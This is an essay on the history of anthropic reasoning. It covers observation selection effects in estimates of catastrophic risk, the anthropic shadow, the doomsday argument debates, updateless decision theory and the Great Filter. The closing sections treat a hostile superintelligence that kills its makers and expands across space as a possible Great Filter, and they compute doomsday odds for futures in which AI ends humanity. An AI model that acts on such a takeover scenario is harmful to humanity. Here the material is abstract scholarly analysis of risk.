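The theory of observation selection effects more clearly influences what he says about natural dangers. Bostrom thinks that the greatest risks of the next couple of centuries come from human activity, and he bases this claim on what he knows about the dangers themselves. He doesn't rely on our species' record of surviving natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, which is subject to a selection effect, since observers can only look back on a past that their ancestors survived. He wonders whether frequent disasters would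 at least make it more likely that we would find ourselves as more primitive humans than we are. To answer that, he would need a solution to the problem of the reference class, and he says that this part of the method "doesn't yet exist".

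## Anthropic reasoning at the Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2024

Bostrom soon had colleagues and a budget to develop the missing part of his method. In 2005 James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur turned futurist, gave the University of Oxford over £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded and directed. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom had already met Martin, and when he heard that Martin wanted to fund research on the future, he made his case to the university's development office. The first grant was enough to employ a few people for three years.

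### A small share of the work

One of Bostrom's first recruits was Anders Sandberg, another Swede, whom he had thanked in his 1996 paper on the doomsday argument. For a time both men lodged in the house of Derek Parfit, whose argument against the self-indication assumption Bostrom had found persuasive. In their early years at the institute, though, they worked mainly on other questions. Its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of human enhancement, and Oxford's part dealt with ways to improve mental abilities. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that three interests gradually emerged: technologies that could change the human condition, risks to humanity's future, and methods for thinking about such uncertain subjects. Anthropic reasoning was one of these methods.

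After 2010 the institute turned increasingly to artificial intelligence, the subject of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It grew to about 40 staff, but its relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy deteriorated. The faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its staff blamed the faculty's bureaucracy, though Sandberg admitted they had put too little effort into university politics.

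In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute said that it helped originate ideas such as existential risk and AI governance, and that it "also did significant work on anthropics". The same page lists 61 key papers under twelve headings, none of which is anthropics. Three of the papers are mainly about how observation selection effects change estimates of catastrophic risk. A few others, on extraterrestrial life, use related reasoning. None of the 61 is mainly about the doomsday argument.

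The institute's researchers may have talked about anthropics more than a list of their papers suggests. In a 2014 photograph in Sandberg's history, Bostrom and a colleague are mailing copies of *Superintelligence*, and the whiteboard behind them shows an analysis of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what a person should believe on waking without knowing what day it is. Sandberg also credits the institute's work on observation selection effects with shaping the three papers on risk, published in 2005, 2010 and 2019. These papers are the best evidence that the debate over the doomsday argument gave the field a method, because they apply ideas from that debate to actual dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes.

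### The date of the Earth's formation

The 2005 paper grew out of fears that collisions in a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, might create a black hole, a lump of strange quark matter, or a bubble of collapsing vacuum, dangers of the kind Leslie had described. An official report concluded that cosmic rays would almost certainly trigger any such disaster before the accelerator did. This is reassuring only if natural disasters of this kind are rare, which the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years might seem to show.

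In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Bostrom and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reject that inference because it ignores the selection effect on records of survival, which Bostrom had pointed out in *Existential Risks*. In their view, our survival does not even seem to rule out the possibility that a typical region of space is sterilised every 10,000 years and that we have been extraordinarily lucky.

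They first look for evidence that does not depend on our survival. If something had turned Mars or Jupiter into a black hole or a ball of strange matter, we would probably still be here, and we would notice the effect of its gravity on the other planets. This has not happened to any planet from Mercury to Neptune in 4.6 billion years. Planets around other stars, and stars more than ten billion years old, provide similar evidence. This kind of evidence does not help with vacuum decay, because the bubble would expand at the speed of light and we could never see it destroy anything before it destroyed us.

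For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles were common, most regions of space would not last that long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets would form at time t if there were no such disasters, and let τ (tau) be the average time before one strikes. The chance that a region survives until t is e^(−t/τ), so the formation dates that observers find should follow this distribution:

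f*(t) ∝ f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If τ were one billion years, a region would have a chance of e^(−5), or about 1 in 150, of lasting five billion years longer than another. Planets as young as ours would then be very rare among those with observers. Nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve once a planet has formed, but this doesn't affect the result, because the chance of a region surviving until a planet forms and then until observers evolve is the product of the chances of surviving each period.

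Tegmark and Bostrom take f(t) from an existing model of planet formation and ask how small τ could be without making the Earth's late date too surprising. They conclude that τ is more than 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, more than 1.6 billion with 99 per cent, and more than 1.1 billion with 99.9 per cent. The last figure gives their main result, that sterilising natural catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. They estimate that a more detailed calculation might change this by a small factor. They add that "we still have plenty to worry about", because the result doesn't cover natural disasters that leave some life behind, or dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases.

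Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected within weeks that the inference contained a "fundamental error". In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent (2005) considers disasters that strike only planets that already exist. If they happen at a constant rate, an old planet and a young one have the same chance of lasting the few billion years that observers need to evolve. A higher rate reduces the number of observers on both kinds of planet in the same proportion, so the rate cannot be inferred from the Earth's formation date. The factor e^(−t/τ) belongs in the formula only if a disaster before a planet's birth would also have prevented the planet from forming.

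Kent is right about asteroids and stray black holes, but a bubble of decayed vacuum would prevent later planets from forming. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes. They deal with most of the other dangers in other ways and use the formation date to put a limit on the risk of vacuum decay, so their result still holds in a narrower form. It is also uncertain whether vacuum decay is possible at all. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), a survey of 20 experts, the average estimate was a 45 per cent chance that our vacuum could decay, with answers ranging from practically zero to 95 per cent. More than half thought that even if it could decay, no technology could trigger it.

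Tegmark and Bostrom also conclude that if dangerous collisions are at least a thousand times more frequent in nature than in accelerators, the annual risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion, which they call "reassuringly small". Kent replies that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven report supports a factor of only ten, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion. With some six billion people alive at the time, that is equivalent to an average of 0.6 deaths a year. Kent argues that even a risk of one in a trillion is far higher than radiation standards would permit, and that the loss would include every future generation.

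### The anthropic shadow

Tegmark and Bostrom were concerned with disasters that nobody survives, while Ćirković, Bostrom's co-author in the exchange with Olum, studied those that people sometimes survive. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), Ćirković thanks the institute for its hospitality while he was conceiving the paper. He argues against the "rare Earth" hypothesis, whose supporters think complex life needs an unusual history, with enough catastrophes to drive evolution forward but not enough to end it. He replies that any observers will find such a history in their past, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous planets usually are.

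His example is a huge volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which according to one speculative theory left only about a thousand people alive. Let P be the probability that such an eruption happens in a given period, and let Q be the probability that humanity survives if it does. We can only look back on the period if there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or if there was one and humanity survived, which has probability PQ. Given that we exist, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an eruption happened:

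P(eruption, given that we exist) = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

This is lower than P unless survival was certain or P is 0 or 1. Ćirković measures the difference by dividing P by it, and calls the result the overconfidence parameter:

P ÷ [PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)] = (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this comes to (0.5 + 0.05) ÷ 0.1, or 5.5. Out of 200 planets like ours, 100 would have no eruption and 100 would have one, and people would survive on ten of the planets that had one. That leaves 110 inhabited planets, and people would find an eruption in their past on only ten of them, or one in eleven. The true rate is one in two, 5.5 times as high. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković concludes that we can learn nothing from the past about how often completely fatal disasters happen.

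One remedy he suggests is to study other planetary systems. The nearby star Tau Ceti seems to be about twice as old as the Sun, yet it may have ten times as much material in comets and asteroids. Any Earth-like planet there probably suffers far more impacts than ours, and we can learn this without relying on Earth's history.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the effect in *Anthropic Shadow*. They argue that people who estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and exploding stars from past frequencies systematically underestimate the risk of disasters that are incompatible with the existence of observers. The paper appeared in *Risk Analysis*, a journal for specialists in ordinary hazards. The editors chose it as the best paper of the year, according to Bostrom's own list, *Papers related to the Anthropic Principle by Nick Bostrom*.

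Before that, Ćirković had written a chapter, *Observation selection effects and global catastrophic risks*, for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection that he edited with Bostrom. Sandberg considers the book and a conference that year important steps in bringing the field together. The chapter first discusses the overconfidence effect, in a part with four subsections. Later sections cover the doomsday argument, which gets no subsections, the Fermi paradox and the simulation argument. Ćirković recommends such indirect methods, as Bostrom had in 2002, and complains that risk analysts almost completely ignore observation selection effects because they usually don't matter for the risks that insurers model.

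### Jack and Jill

The philosopher Teruji Thomas, of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thinks that the effect does not matter for catastrophic risks either. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, finds the exact position of the 2010 paper hard to work out, but argues that the factor of 5.5 is the wrong thing to calculate. Someone who already knows that the true rate is one in two should expect survivors to find eruptions in only about one period in eleven. But a person studying the geological record has to estimate the true rate from the record. Thomas argues that if a long enough record shows eruptions in one period in eleven, one in eleven is the right estimate.

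This is because survival is itself evidence. Suppose people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption. The table compares two possible true rates, again with a one-in-ten chance of surviving an eruption.

| | True rate 1 in 2 | True rate 1 in 11 | Which rate the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | the low rate, by about 280 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that humanity survived | 39% | 10% | the high rate, by about 4 to 1 |
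| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% | the low rate, by about 72 to 1 |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Given that humanity survived, we should expect a quiet past even if eruptions are common. The top row shows a much larger effect, which is that humanity would probably not have survived if eruptions were common. Thomas says that anyone who uses only the middle row neglects a base rate. Together, the two effects support a true rate close to the observed one. In general, the chance of k eruptions in n periods without extinction is proportional to P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k. Q^k does not depend on P, so the value of P that makes the record most likely is k/n, as it would be in estimating the bias of a coin.

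Thomas argues that our survival is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare, despite the obvious objection that we could never have found one in our own past. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who belongs to a civilisation on Mars that eruptions on Earth cannot harm. Jill could have discovered that the Earth was dead, but she finds that it has survived, with a few eruptions along the way. She should clearly treat that survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about the Earth's history. The only important difference is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why this should change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

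Thomas also explains why the anthropic shadow is tempting. Suppose a researcher looks for ten people aged a hundred who eat a Mediterranean diet, and finds that none of them has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose people who had survived. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached a hundred, that would be evidence. Thomas thinks we need further argument before assuming that our situation is like the first case.

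He was not the first to have doubts. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on the *anthropic shadow* includes a 2019 question from the user tobycrisford about the reasoning behind the effect. By 2022 the same user had written *Against Anthropic Shadow*, which argues that we should ignore the effect, though tobycrisford was "extremely uncertain".

### One Earth or many

Thomas's example contains only one Earth, and the answer can change if there are many. Suppose the universe has an enormous number of planets, all with the same rate of eruptions, and observers appear only after eleven periods. Some planets will then survive whatever the rate is, and all observers will live on those planets. A person who applies the self-sampling assumption to all these observers therefore learns nothing about the rate from the survival of their own planet. The anthropic shadow is real for that person, because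 only the middle row of the table counts as evidence, and it favours the high rate by about 4 to 1.

Under the self-indication assumption, the low rate is again favoured by 72 to 1, as in the top row, because more planets survive and more observers exist if eruptions are rare. Someone who uses this assumption to reject the doomsday argument should therefore also reject the anthropic shadow.

Bostrom rejects the self-indication assumption, so his belief in the anthropic shadow is at least consistent. Thomas would prefer to leave these theories out, because he thinks our ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on speculation about what a person ought to believe before they know who they are. If eruptions are frequent, this particular planet is unlikely to survive eleven periods, and for Thomas that is enough to make its survival evidence that eruptions are less frequent. That seems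 the more natural way to reason about volcanoes, but it doesn't refute someone who accepts Bostrom's theory and thinks the universe is very large.

Thomas makes the same criticism of Tegmark and Bostrom. If we treat the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as a period without vacuum decay here, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the average time between such events is more than about 4.5 billion years. This bound is more reassuring than their figure of 2.5 billion years, and it doesn't require a model of planet formation.

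### Two hundred thousand years

The last of the three papers, *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), uses how long our species has lasted to estimate the risk from all natural causes together, including ones nobody has thought of. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the institute, used this kind of reasoning again in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk.

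If the risk of extinction is μ (mu) per year, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If the annual risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If the annual risk were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and using its age instead reduces the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

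These figures set an upper limit on the risk but do not estimate its actual size. They apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller since the species began. An ordinary disease that can now spread by air travel, for example, may be more dangerous than it was for early humans.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then ask whether an observation selection effect could have misled them. People had to develop language, writing and science before anyone could date a fossil. If that development always takes a long time, anyone who can do the calculation will find a long history behind them even if the risk of extinction is high. The researchers test four models of how humans might have reached this stage: a single chance event, an event that becomes more likely with time, a series of steps, and a fixed waiting period.

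In the first model the bias is small. Even if the chance event were so improbable that it would normally take billions of years, the strictest limit would rise only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. This is because in a very dangerous world, only species that developed science unusually fast would survive to use it. Suppose that extinction typically comes after a thousand years and science typically takes a million. The few species that succeed will do so after about a thousand years, so the history they find behind them will be much shorter than ours.

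The fixed waiting period is the only model that completely undermines the estimate. If science always takes 200,000 years, no one can observe a shorter history, so the length of ours provides no information. Models with very many steps, or with a chance that rises very steeply, come close to having the same effect. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such models implausible because they make early success almost impossible. As evidence that some groups developed much faster than others, they note that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

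Other species provide an independent check, because their survival has little to do with whether we can do science. The fossil record suggests that a typical mammal species faces an annual extinction risk of less than 2 in a million. *Homo erectus* lasted for more than 1.7 million years. The evidence about the Toba eruption is especially useful for judging the anthropic shadow. If Toba had nearly wiped us out and we had survived by luck, we would expect severe losses among our close relatives. But most great apes show no sign of a population collapse at that time, and human communities in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after the eruption.

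The paper also cites Tegmark and Bostrom's result as its figure for vacuum decay. Thomas agrees with the basic calculation but thinks the four models are unnecessary. On his view, if our ancestors needed 200,000 years to develop science, their surviving that long is good evidence of low risk. Both sides therefore accept much the same limits but disagree about whether those limits needed a defence against selection effects.

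### Survival time and birth rank

*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) applies the doomsday argument in a Bayesian calculation that allows for different arrangements of observers in the universe. It holds that giving more weight to large populations does not avoid the argument's conclusion. It puts the current annual risk of a global catastrophe at more than 0.2 per cent, which would add up to about 18 per cent over a century if it stayed constant.

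| Source | Which danger | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Bostrom | Sterilisation by a natural catastrophe | at most about 1 in a billion |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Human extinction from natural causes | almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, probably below 1 in 87,000 |
| *Apocalypse Now?* | Global catastrophe from any cause | above 1 in 500 |

These estimates are compatible, since nearly all the risk could come from human activity. But they use different evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count years, and their result would be the same if the population had been ten times larger throughout history. They apply it to the future only by assuming that natural dangers have not grown. The doomsday argument depends on the number of people, because it compares our position in the order of births with positions that might exist later. It is therefore meant to cover every cause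 of extinction, including weapons nobody has invented yet, without requiring evidence about any of them.

Tegmark and Bostrom's paper comes closest to the doomsday argument. They treat the Earth's date of formation as a random draw from the dates that observers find, much as Leslie treats our birth rank as a random draw from all human births. They thank Leslie for his comments. But they compare us with observers on other planets rather than with later generations of humans, so they don't need to know how many people will ever live. Their draw also favours the opposite conclusion, because the Earth's lateness in cosmic history is good news, whereas our early birth rank is bad news in the doomsday argument.

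Some writers have also tried to draw a warning about the future from the anthropic shadow. *A Pin and a Balloon* accepts that survivors underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes, but argues that in most plausible cases this shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of only ten to a hundred, which still leaves millions of years. It gives more weight to the possibility that a catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon. Its main example is runaway global warming. This could be true of a danger that builds up over time, but one that strikes at random at a constant rate, as in the simple models above, is never overdue.

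None of the institute's three papers gives a figure for the total risk from human activity. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it is probably greater than the natural risk, but they base this on particular dangers and admit that it requires much more speculation. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume, the risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes together.

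## From the Extropians list to LessWrong: the argument in debates about AI

The Future of Humanity Institute's papers on natural disasters left out artificial intelligence, the danger that many of its researchers came to fear most. Subscribers to the Extropians mailing list had been discussing AI alongside the doomsday argument since the 1990s. They expected nanotechnology, uploading and superintelligent machines, and many hoped to live long enough to benefit. The doomsday argument was especially bad news for them because it implies that the huge posthuman population they looked forward to is improbable.

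### Hanson against Bostrom, 1998

In July 1997 a subscriber using the name Hagbard Celine complained that the argument assumed two human races, one with a doomsday and one without. Bostrom denied this. The argument works only if the two races are rival possibilities and just one is real. If a race of 200 billion people and a race of 200 trillion both existed, each would have exactly one person with any given birth rank up to 200 billion, so someone who knew their rank but not their race would have no reason to think they belonged to the shorter-lived one.

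Hanson thought this difference should not matter. On 14 August 1998, after spending a day with Leslie's book, Bostrom's paper and two critical articles, he posted four objections. The most important relied on the self-indication assumption, which he accepted even if the other universes are merely possible. Bostrom replied the next day that he had once thought this assumption refuted the Doomsday Argument, but had changed his mind because of Parfit's point about coincidences and problems with infinite populations.

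Hanson also said that the argument predicts "change" and not necessarily doom, since creatures like us could end by having very different descendants. Bostrom considered this a viable reading, though little comfort to anyone who hoped to live to see the posthuman world. Hanson also warned against defining "like us" as everything at least as smart as we are. He thought it fairer to exclude smarter creatures as well as dumber ones.

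His remaining objection was that a large effect is hard to get. If every total up to some maximum is equally likely, he said, a low birth rank reduces the expected number of humans by less than a factor of ten. Bostrom pointed out that the factor grows without limit as the maximum rises. Both had a point, because the factor grows very slowly, as roughly half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the maximum to our rank. A maximum a thousand times our rank gives a factor of about 3.5. To reach ten, the maximum must be nearly 500 million times our rank, which is absurd for a species confined to Earth but not for one that might fill a galaxy.

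Hanson had added that alien observers weaken the argument, as Bostrom himself had shown. Bostrom replied that our not being posthuman suggests there have not been many alien posthumans either. He argued that if there are few alien species, they weaken the argument only slightly, and if there are many, nearly all of them must die out before becoming posthuman, which gives us little reason to expect to do better. A version of this argument reappeared twelve years later in the debate about the Great Filter.

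### Could you have been a rock?

Hanson wanted the argument stated formally, with a list of possible states and a prior probability for each. On 17 August, Bostrom attempted this with two equally likely worlds, a long one with an early and a late period and a short one that ends after the early period. Someone who has forgotten which period they are in should think they have a one-in-two chance of being early if the world is the long one. If they then learn that they are early, the probability of the long world falls from a half to a third.

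In *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, Hanson (1998) built a larger model with four universes, each with four places and five moments in time. Every combination of place and time holds a rock, a monkey, a human or a posthuman. Humans never evolve in the first universe. In the second they die out quickly and leave the monkeys behind. In the third they displace the monkeys and then die out, and in the fourth they become spacefaring posthumans. A human at the third moment can rule out only the first universe, so the ordinary probability of being in the second is one in three. A believer in the doomsday argument instead divides each universe's prior probability among the members of the reference class in that universe, so the result depends on which class is used.

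| Reference class | Members if humans die out quickly | Members if they displace the monkeys | Members if they become posthuman | Probability of the quick end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and posthumans | 1 | 3 | 7 | 68% |
| Humans only | 1 | 3 | 3 | 60% |
| Monkeys, humans and posthumans | 8 | 6 | 10 | 32% |

(The essay gives 72 per cent for the first row, but its formula gives 68.) If the reference class includes monkeys, the shift disappears, because a universe where humans die out quickly still has many monkeys.

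Hanson proposed dividing the prior among all the places and times, including those occupied by rocks. Every universe has twenty of them, so the probability of the quick end goes back to one in three. Bostrom had already argued that nobody can treat themselves as a random material object, because someone with amnesia so deep that they remembered only being a material object could no longer hold opinions about probability. Hanson replied that our being conscious makes no difference to the universe, so a description of its possible states should not start from consciousness. He admitted that his approach ran into difficulties with infinite universes and with universes of different sizes. If nobody could fix them, he would go back to describing universes without asking which person in them he was.

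After two weeks, Hanson wanted to end the debate. His *Doomsday Closing Argument* (1998) describes a musician on tour who wakes up with a hangover and no memory of their career. A quarter of musicians have lasting careers, but they spend three times as many nights in hotels as the rest, so the musician should put the chance of a lasting career at a half. Hanson concluded that amnesia is a reason for optimism, and that it is a mistake to assign an amnesiac the ordinary probability of doom and then raise it when they learn their birth rank. In the *Anthropic Preprint Archive*, his annotated list of papers, Bostrom judged that Hanson had committed himself to the self-indication assumption, and he thought that anyone who did so had to face the presumptuous philosopher objection.

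### Yudkowsky's answer, 1999

The subject came up again in March 1999, when subscribers were discussing Wei Dai's puzzle about a digit that nobody can calculate. In the puzzle, eleven people see the correct digit and nine others see nine different wrong ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was nineteen and already writing about how to design a superintelligent AI, agreed that the digit you see is probably the right one. Bostrom asked whether he knew that the same reasoning leads to the doomsday argument.

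Yudkowsky answered that the argument fails if the population grows forever, and that every earlier generation that used it would have been wrong. He also had a more personal reason. He expected to play a part in the Singularity, the arrival of superintelligence, and thought this made him very unusual. If he had to explain away everything unusual about himself, he would have to conclude that he was a computer simulation or a character in a book, since there are more books than people. He hadn't quite decided about the argument, but he would reject it as long as he thought the world was real.

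Bostrom answered each point. He wrote that the infinite case is a problem for everyone but doesn't settle the finite one. The argument doesn't imply that the present generation will be the last, so nobody yet knows whether it would have misled our grandparents. Characters in books observe nothing, so they are not in the reference class, though simulated people might be.

That week Bostrom told another subscriber, Peter Passaro, that the argument could make efforts to reduce the risks "seem even more justified". He found one implication frightening. If humanity is close to a point after which almost nothing can destroy it, the argument suggests we will probably die out before we get there.

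### Where the subscribers went

The people Bostrom had thanked in his *Investigations* went on to do very different things. Sandberg joined him in Oxford, and by 2013 Hanson was a research associate of the institute there. David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998. Hal Finney, a cryptographer, received the first bitcoin payment. Mark Gubrud made one of the earliest uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Bostrom also thanked critics of the argument such as Korb, Oliver and Kopf. These people shared an interest in the doomsday argument, but most of the transhumanists among them were on the list for its discussion of technology and would probably have met anyway.

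In 2006 Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky became the other main writer. In 2009 Yudkowsky's essays became the basis of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning whose members also worried about AI. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows Dai posting to the Extropians list from 1997, to his own "everything-list" from 1998 and to LessWrong from 2009. He spent much of that time trying to work out how to reason about one's place among observers, and his eventual answer was a theory of decisions.

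### Choosing a policy

Dai set out the theory in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision procedure, which has access to its own source code and to a string of data containing all its memories and observations, and which must choose an output. An ordinary agent would first use the data to revise its beliefs and then pick the best act. An updateless agent instead chooses a complete policy before looking at the data, and then follows that policy.

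McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over every possible history E

Here f is a policy that assigns an output to every possible input, M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent follows that policy, and U(E) is how good that history would be. The agent finds the policy with the highest sum of M(f, E) × U(E) over all histories and applies it to whatever input arrives. It never revises the probabilities of the histories.

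An agent like this asks what everyone in its position should do, and never how probable an early end is given its birth rank. Suppose the total number of humans has the usual two possible values, 200 billion with a prior of 5 per cent and 200 trillion with a prior of 95 per cent. Each of the first 200 billion people can buy a ticket that pays $100 if the total is 200 billion. They all reason alike, so either all of them buy or none do. If they buy and the total is 200 billion, every human who ever lives gains. If the total is 200 trillion, the buyers lose the price of the ticket, but they are only a thousandth of all humans.

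| What the agent wants to maximise | Highest price worth paying | Price suggested by |
|---|---|---|
| Total gains, added up over everyone | $5 | the ordinary estimate |
| The average gain per person | about $98 | the doomsday argument |

Two updateless agents could agree on every probability and still bet differently, because an agent that wants the best average result will act as if the doomsday argument is sound, while one that wants the best total will ignore it. *Anthropic decision theory*, a Future of Humanity Institute report by Stuart Armstrong, develops a version of this approach and applies it to the doomsday argument and the presumptuous philosopher. It also discusses the assumption that everyone will choose alike. Armstrong calls some beliefs of this kind self-confirming, because agents who believe their decisions are linked make them so by believing it.

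Some people on LessWrong felt that the updateless approach avoided the problem. A person who goes through many experiments that copy observers will see some results more often than others, and how often should not depend on the person's ethics. This complaint has less force when the approach is applied to the doomsday argument, since nobody can watch humanity end repeatedly and count the results. People who want to prevent extinction because the future could contain so many lives care about totals, so if they use the updateless approach, they should act on the ordinary estimate of the risk.

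### Grace and the Great Filter

Hanson had used the self-indication assumption to escape the doomsday argument. Katja Grace, then an Australian undergraduate, showed in a March blog post, *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010), that the same assumption leads back to a gloomy conclusion when combined with the Great Filter.

Space looks dead, so very few planets can produce a civilisation that spreads across it. *SIA doomsday* uses a model with three planets and three stages of life. We are at the second stage, and the third is colonising the galaxy. Only one planet reaches the third stage, but the step that stops the other two could come at any of three points, each with the same prior probability.

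| Where the filter lies | Planets that reach each stage | Total | Planets at our stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Between the first and second | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Between the second and third | 3, 3, 1 | 7 | 3 |

Under the self-indication assumption, we first multiply the probabilities by the totals, which gives 3:5:7. Because we know we are at the second stage, we then multiply by the share of each total at that stage, which is 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7. The result is 1:1:3, so there is a 60 per cent chance that the filter is still ahead of us. With a million planets instead of three, this would be practically certain.

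In the ordinary doomsday argument, both histories contain the same people up to now, so knowing our birth rank cancels the preference for the longer history. In Grace's model, the hypotheses disagree about how many civilisations are at our stage, so knowing our stage cannot cancel the preference for worlds where such civilisations are common. The whole filter must be strong enough to explain why we see no other civilisations, so if reaching our stage is easy, getting beyond it must be hard.

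Grace went further in her honours thesis, which found that three rival principles all increase the estimate of how much of the filter lies ahead. She summarises the finding in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*. Two of the principles are the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions. The third, full non-indexical conditioning, favours a world in proportion to the chance that somebody in it has exactly your experiences. It usually agrees with self-indication, because a larger population makes such a person more likely. The self-sampling result depends on the reference class. If that class runs from us to similar people in the future, the result is essentially the old doomsday argument.

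In response, Hanson wrote that March, "I now drastically increase my estimate of our existential risk", and he became far keener on building refuges. In November, in *Beware future filters*, he pointed out that none of more than 10²⁰ visible stars has given rise to a visible civilisation. If even a tenth of that filter, measured in powers of ten, still lies ahead, our chance of getting through is below 1 per cent. The filter was his main reason for worrying about existential risk. He gave the doomsday argument some weight, though not much because he found self-sampling implausible, and gave little to informal models of particular dangers. Hanson clearly revised his estimate of humanity's danger because of reasoning about observers, but that reasoning relied on the assumption that cancels the doomsday shift.

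He still thought most of the filter was probably behind us, perhaps at the origin of life. Others attacked the argument itself. Armstrong had accepted it when he met Grace, but withdrew his support in *SIA won't doom you* because the argument ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and its silence is evidence of a filter only if other civilisations have had time to spread. If planets like ours have only recently begun to produce civilisations, a great many could be at our stage with no particular catastrophe ahead of them.

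*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* uses Grace's own assumption to argue against her conclusion. If the self-indication assumption favours worlds that contain many people with our experiences, it should count simulated people too. A civilisation that survives could simulate vastly more of them than ever lived on ordinary planets, so the assumption favours worlds where some civilisations survive. One critic's post objecting to Grace's argument is now titled *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* and opens with an admission that the argument works after all.

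### A hostile AI should be visible

The Great Filter has to explain why the sky looks empty. Nuclear war could do so, because a dead civilisation builds nothing. A hostile superintelligence would also kill its makers, but if it then rebuilt the surrounding stars to suit its own goals, astronomers elsewhere ought to notice. Grace made this point in 2010 and Hanson agreed, writing that "we'd see the paperclips out there", a reference to the stock example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. For the same reason he ruled out fast-spreading grey goo and descendants whose values differ from ours. His remaining candidates were slow grey goo, engineered pandemics, sudden climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian government that ends growth, and unfriendly aliens. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 LessWrong post about "unfriendly" AI, discusses a similar remark by Hanson.

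A reader of Grace's thesis summary concluded that AI should matter less, relative to other risks, than people had thought. A stronger argument is that if almost no civilisation at our stage ever visibly changes the sky, then almost none builds an expanding AI, friendly or hostile. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, another LessWrong post, reasons along these lines. It suggests that something will stop our growth, possibly self-destruction, but not machines that consume resources without limit.

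There are at least two ways around this. An AI might destroy its makers and then stop, having no use for other stars. Or it might expand at close to the speed of light. Like a bubble of decaying vacuum, it would then arrive almost as soon as anyone could see it coming, so an empty sky is little evidence about whether such fast-expanding AIs exist.

### Counting the machines

The filter is about planets. The original doomsday argument is about individual observers, and it gives different verdicts on AI depending on which machines one counts. Take three possible futures:

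- AI kills everyone when there have been 200 billion humans, and no machine has experiences
- there are 200 billion humans, followed by 200 trillion conscious machines
- there are 200 trillion humans and no conscious machines.

Suppose that the ordinary evidence gives the first two 5 per cent each and the third 90 per cent.

| | AI ends all experience | Conscious machines succeed us | Long human future |
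|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimate | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Only humans in the reference class | 49.6% | 49.6% | 0.9% |
| Humans and conscious machines in the class | 98.1% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| With the self-indication assumption, either class | 5% | 5% | 90% |

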